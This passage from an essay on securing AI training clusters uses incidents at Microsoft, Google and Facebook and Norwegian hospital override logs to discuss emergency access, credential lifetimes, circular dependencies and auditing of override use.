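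Credentials are probably the greater danger, and the risk is almost the same as in Microsoft's case. A training process often holds a credential for the storage system where it saves checkpoints. This credential is as small as Microsoft's key and sits in ordinary server memory, so a dump can contain it even when NVIDIA's settings leave out GPU memory. If the storage system accepts the credential from other machines, a thief could use it to download a complete checkpoint. Credentials that expire within an hour greatly reduce this risk.

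Microsoft tried to remove secrets from dumps and then scan for any that remained. Both methods depend on software recognising a secret, which is harder for weights than for keys because weights have no standard format and look like arbitrary numbers. Exporting only approved fields, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

Weights also differ from keys in that nobody can cancel them after a theft. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in late June 2023 and almost immediately saw the group fall back on phishing. A theft of weights might also go unnoticed. Microsoft learned of its intrusion only because the State Department had written its own alert, using a detailed access log that came with a more expensive licence.

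### Google's locked safe

An operator that responds to such cases by restricting all access can lose access to its own systems. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happened at Google on 27 September 2012.

Google's transport team emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on the company's buses had changed. The employees looked up the new one in an internal password manager, which Google had built years earlier for a small group of system administrators. The main copy of the service stopped responding, traffic moved to the backup, and the backup failed too. The engineer on call had no experience with such a failure because the service had run for five years without an outage.

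To restart the service, the engineer needed a smart card that unlocked its encryption hardware. Google kept these cards in safes at several offices. Colleagues in Australia could not open their safe because its combination was stored in the offline password manager. A colleague in California had memorised the combination to the safe there and fetched a card, but the restart still failed. The Australians then spent an hour opening their safe with a power drill, and their cards produced the same error. The team took another hour to realise that a green light on the card reader did not mean that the card was inserted correctly. They turned the card over, and the service restarted.

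The safe in Australia is an example of a circular dependency, in which repairing a system depends on the system that has failed. But the main reason for the delay was that nobody knew how to insert the card. The team had a working card from California before anyone started drilling the safe, and still lost the next two hours. One practice restart would probably have saved those two hours, whereas keeping the combination elsewhere would not have.

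### Facebook's seven-hour outage

Facebook (now Meta) ran into a much larger circular dependency on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare network capacity disconnected all the company's data centres from one another. A bug in an audit tool kept it from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, then withdrew from the internet, as they automatically do when they cannot reach a data centre.

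Facebook (2021) reports that the engineers then lost both their ordinary remote access and the separate backup network, and that many of their diagnostic tools failed because they relied on DNS. The company sent people to the data centres, but security procedures slowed them down, and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access.

Other reports describe a more complete lockout. DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that the outage lasted seven hours and that employees could not get into their offices or use the company's own security login. Communications of the ACM, relying on news reports, states that engineers could not enter the data centres at all. Facebook's first-hand account is probably more accurate on that point, though the company had some reason to play the problem down. None of these accounts states how much of the seven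 hours security measures caused.

Facebook concluded that better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. This argument is stronger for a training cluster, because a stalled run mostly costs its owner money, while an outage at Facebook cuts off users worldwide. Even if security measures caused all seven hours of the delay, that is only 0.3% of a 90-day run. An operator should accept an occasional long wait rather than build a less secure way in.

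Practice helped Facebook restore its services. Power use in individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, so switching everything back on at once could have overloaded its systems. Its engineers had never rehearsed losing the whole network between data centres, but they had rehearsed the loss of entire regions, and they brought services back gradually without another major failure.

### Finding circular dependencies in advance

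Staff can find many of these loops by checking, for each thing an emergency login needs, whether the same outage could disable it. The table shows this check for the 02:00 example from the earlier section on emergency access.

| What the engineer needs | How an outage could take it away | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The approval service | It runs on the cluster that failed | A second copy at another site |
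| The gateway's address | DNS is down | A list of addresses on the engineer's laptop |
| A way to reach the approver | The company's chat service is down | Phone numbers on paper, and phones that do not use the company's network |
| Entry to the building | The badge readers cannot contact their server | Mechanical keys, with guards who check names against a printed list |
| Instructions | The internal website is down | A printed copy at each site |
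| Keys that decrypt checkpoints | The key server cannot start | Smart cards at two sites, with the safe combinations stored outside the company's systems |

Locking down a cluster can create the circular dependency in the last row of the table. Some designs give a machine its decryption keys only after another service has checked its software. If that service runs on machines that need the same check, the cluster works until a power cut stops every machine at once, and then none of them can start. A review of the design on paper could easily miss this. The safest time to test a full restart is before training begins, when the machines hold no weights.

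Joyner, McCune and colleagues, in *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of Google's book, advise that emergency credentials should not depend on the normal login service. A backup route can be less convenient, but its access policy must be just as strict. They also warn that short-lived credentials become a "time bomb" when an outage lasts longer than they do. If staff receive emergency credentials on a fixed schedule, the outage may begin just before the next renewal, so the credentials need:

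lifetime ≥ time between renewals + longest expected outage

If credentials are renewed daily and an outage could last 12 hours, they must be valid for at least 36 hours, which is a long time for a credential that opens a machine holding weights. An operator can instead use one-hour certificates, issued on request by an authority that does not depend on the cluster, and keep offline keys in a safe in case that authority fails too. Switching off expiry checks during an outage would be worse than either option, because stolen certificates that had expired would work again. Joyner and colleagues would rather have a login key with no expiry date than skip the check.

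People can fail as easily as the technology. Google built an emergency mode into browser extensions that its staff already used, so that staff would have less to learn under pressure. Joyner and colleagues also recommend setting a maximum gap between practice sessions and reminding anyone who exceeds it. On a training cluster, engineers can practise the whole procedure on a machine that holds no model weights.

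### Hospital staff who override the rules every day

Frequent use of emergency access is harmful, except in practice sessions. The best data on constant use comes from hospitals, where computer systems usually grant access to a patient's record based on an employee's job and department. Patients move between departments unpredictably, so staff also need a way to override these rules.

Norwegian systems have two kinds of override. The general one, called actualisation, is for unforeseen legitimate work that the normal rules don't cover. An employee chooses a reason from a list or types one, then opens the record. The stricter emergency override typically requires a reason and a password, opens only part of the record at a time, and expires.

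*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed one hospital system's logs and found that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for these to count as exceptions. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, cites Røstad's research at eight hospitals, where staff used the general override for 17% of all accesses to records in one month.

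The raw counts are less reliable because they don't fit the percentages. Hystad reports 54,096 general overrides, or 17% of accesses, which implies about 318,000 accesses in total. It also reports 67 emergency overrides, or 0.07%, which implies only about 96,000. The counts may be of patients instead of accesses. The emergency override was rare on either measure. Staff used the general override about 800 times as often according to the raw counts, and about 240 times as often according to the percentages.

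The rate was similar at another hospital, Rikshospitalet in Oslo, where staff used the general override to reach about 15% of the documents they opened. A third of the staff who used it most did not deliberately choose a reason. In interviews with 17 frequent users, about half called the override irritating and the other half said people get used to it.

Most of these employees were probably doing their jobs, but a curious employee looking up a neighbour leaves almost the same record as a nurse treating a new patient. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because the log was so large and the reasons recorded in it were uninformative.

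### How much of the log anyone checks

Rikshospitalet's staff looked up records more than a million times in October 2010. If 15% of those were overrides, reviewers would have had about 150,000 to check. At one minute each, this would have taken 2,500 hours, a month's work for about 16 full-time employees. Hospitals instead checked samples, mostly the records of well-known people and of patients who had asked to know who viewed their files.

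Software can reduce millions of look-ups to a list short enough for people to investigate. In a pilot that ended in 2012, Oslo University Hospital wrote 17 descriptions of suspicious behaviour and tested eight of them on about 7.3 million look-ups. The software gave 150 look-ups an especially high score, and managers followed up 29, or about one in 250,000 of the look-ups tested. Hystad does not report how many of the 29 were misuse, and nobody could know how many cases the software had missed, so the pilot does not show that software reduces misuse.

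Some evidence suggests that logging can deter people from reading information they should read. In one Norwegian survey, 5.1% of respondents had avoided reading such information at least once because the system would record it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading it. Logging presumably discourages some snooping too, but these surveys measured only the unwanted effect.

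### Keeping emergency logins rare on a cluster

Hospitals allow access when in doubt because a refusal could harm a patient. Refusing access to a training cluster loses only GPU time, so its operator can refuse when in doubt.

There are also far fewer requests. On the earlier estimate of four emergency logins every five days for 100,000 GPUs, reviewers would have about 24 sessions a month. Spending an hour on each would take less than one working week. But if engineers logged in for 17% of failures, the share of accesses that went through the override in Norway, reviewers would have about 400 sessions a month. Two or three full-time reviewers could still cover them, but they might start to skim after seeing so many ordinary sessions.

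Each login matters much more, though, because a shell on one server can expose a sixteenth of a model like Llama 3, while a hospital override typically opens one patient's record. A hospital can also detect some misuse from patterns across millions of look-ups, but 24 sessions are too few for that.

Exceptions probably become routine in the same way when engineers debug training runs. Norwegian staff used the general override because the normal rules did not fit their work, and engineers will keep asking for a shell if they can't get information they often need from an approved tool. The stated reasons can lose their meaning in the same way. If a ticket called "unstable training job" stays open for three months, engineers can cite it in every request and pass an automatic check. An operator could require a new ticket for each failure and look for recurring reasons.

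Staff in Norway rarely used the emergency override, the strictest route, possibly because they had an easier one for everyday problems. On a training cluster, the narrow tools and individually approved commands described earlier could serve as the easier route. The operator would still have to review its use, since misuse could otherwise move there.

Overrides can become less common without security improving. When staff at Sørlandet hospital in southern Norway complained that the override was cumbersome, the hospital responded partly by giving people broader normal access than it had originally wanted. A training operator could also reduce emergency logins by giving engineers standing access. It should therefore count emergency logins, grants of standing access, and exceptions to its rules together. Anthropic, for one, has been trying to reduce such exceptions.
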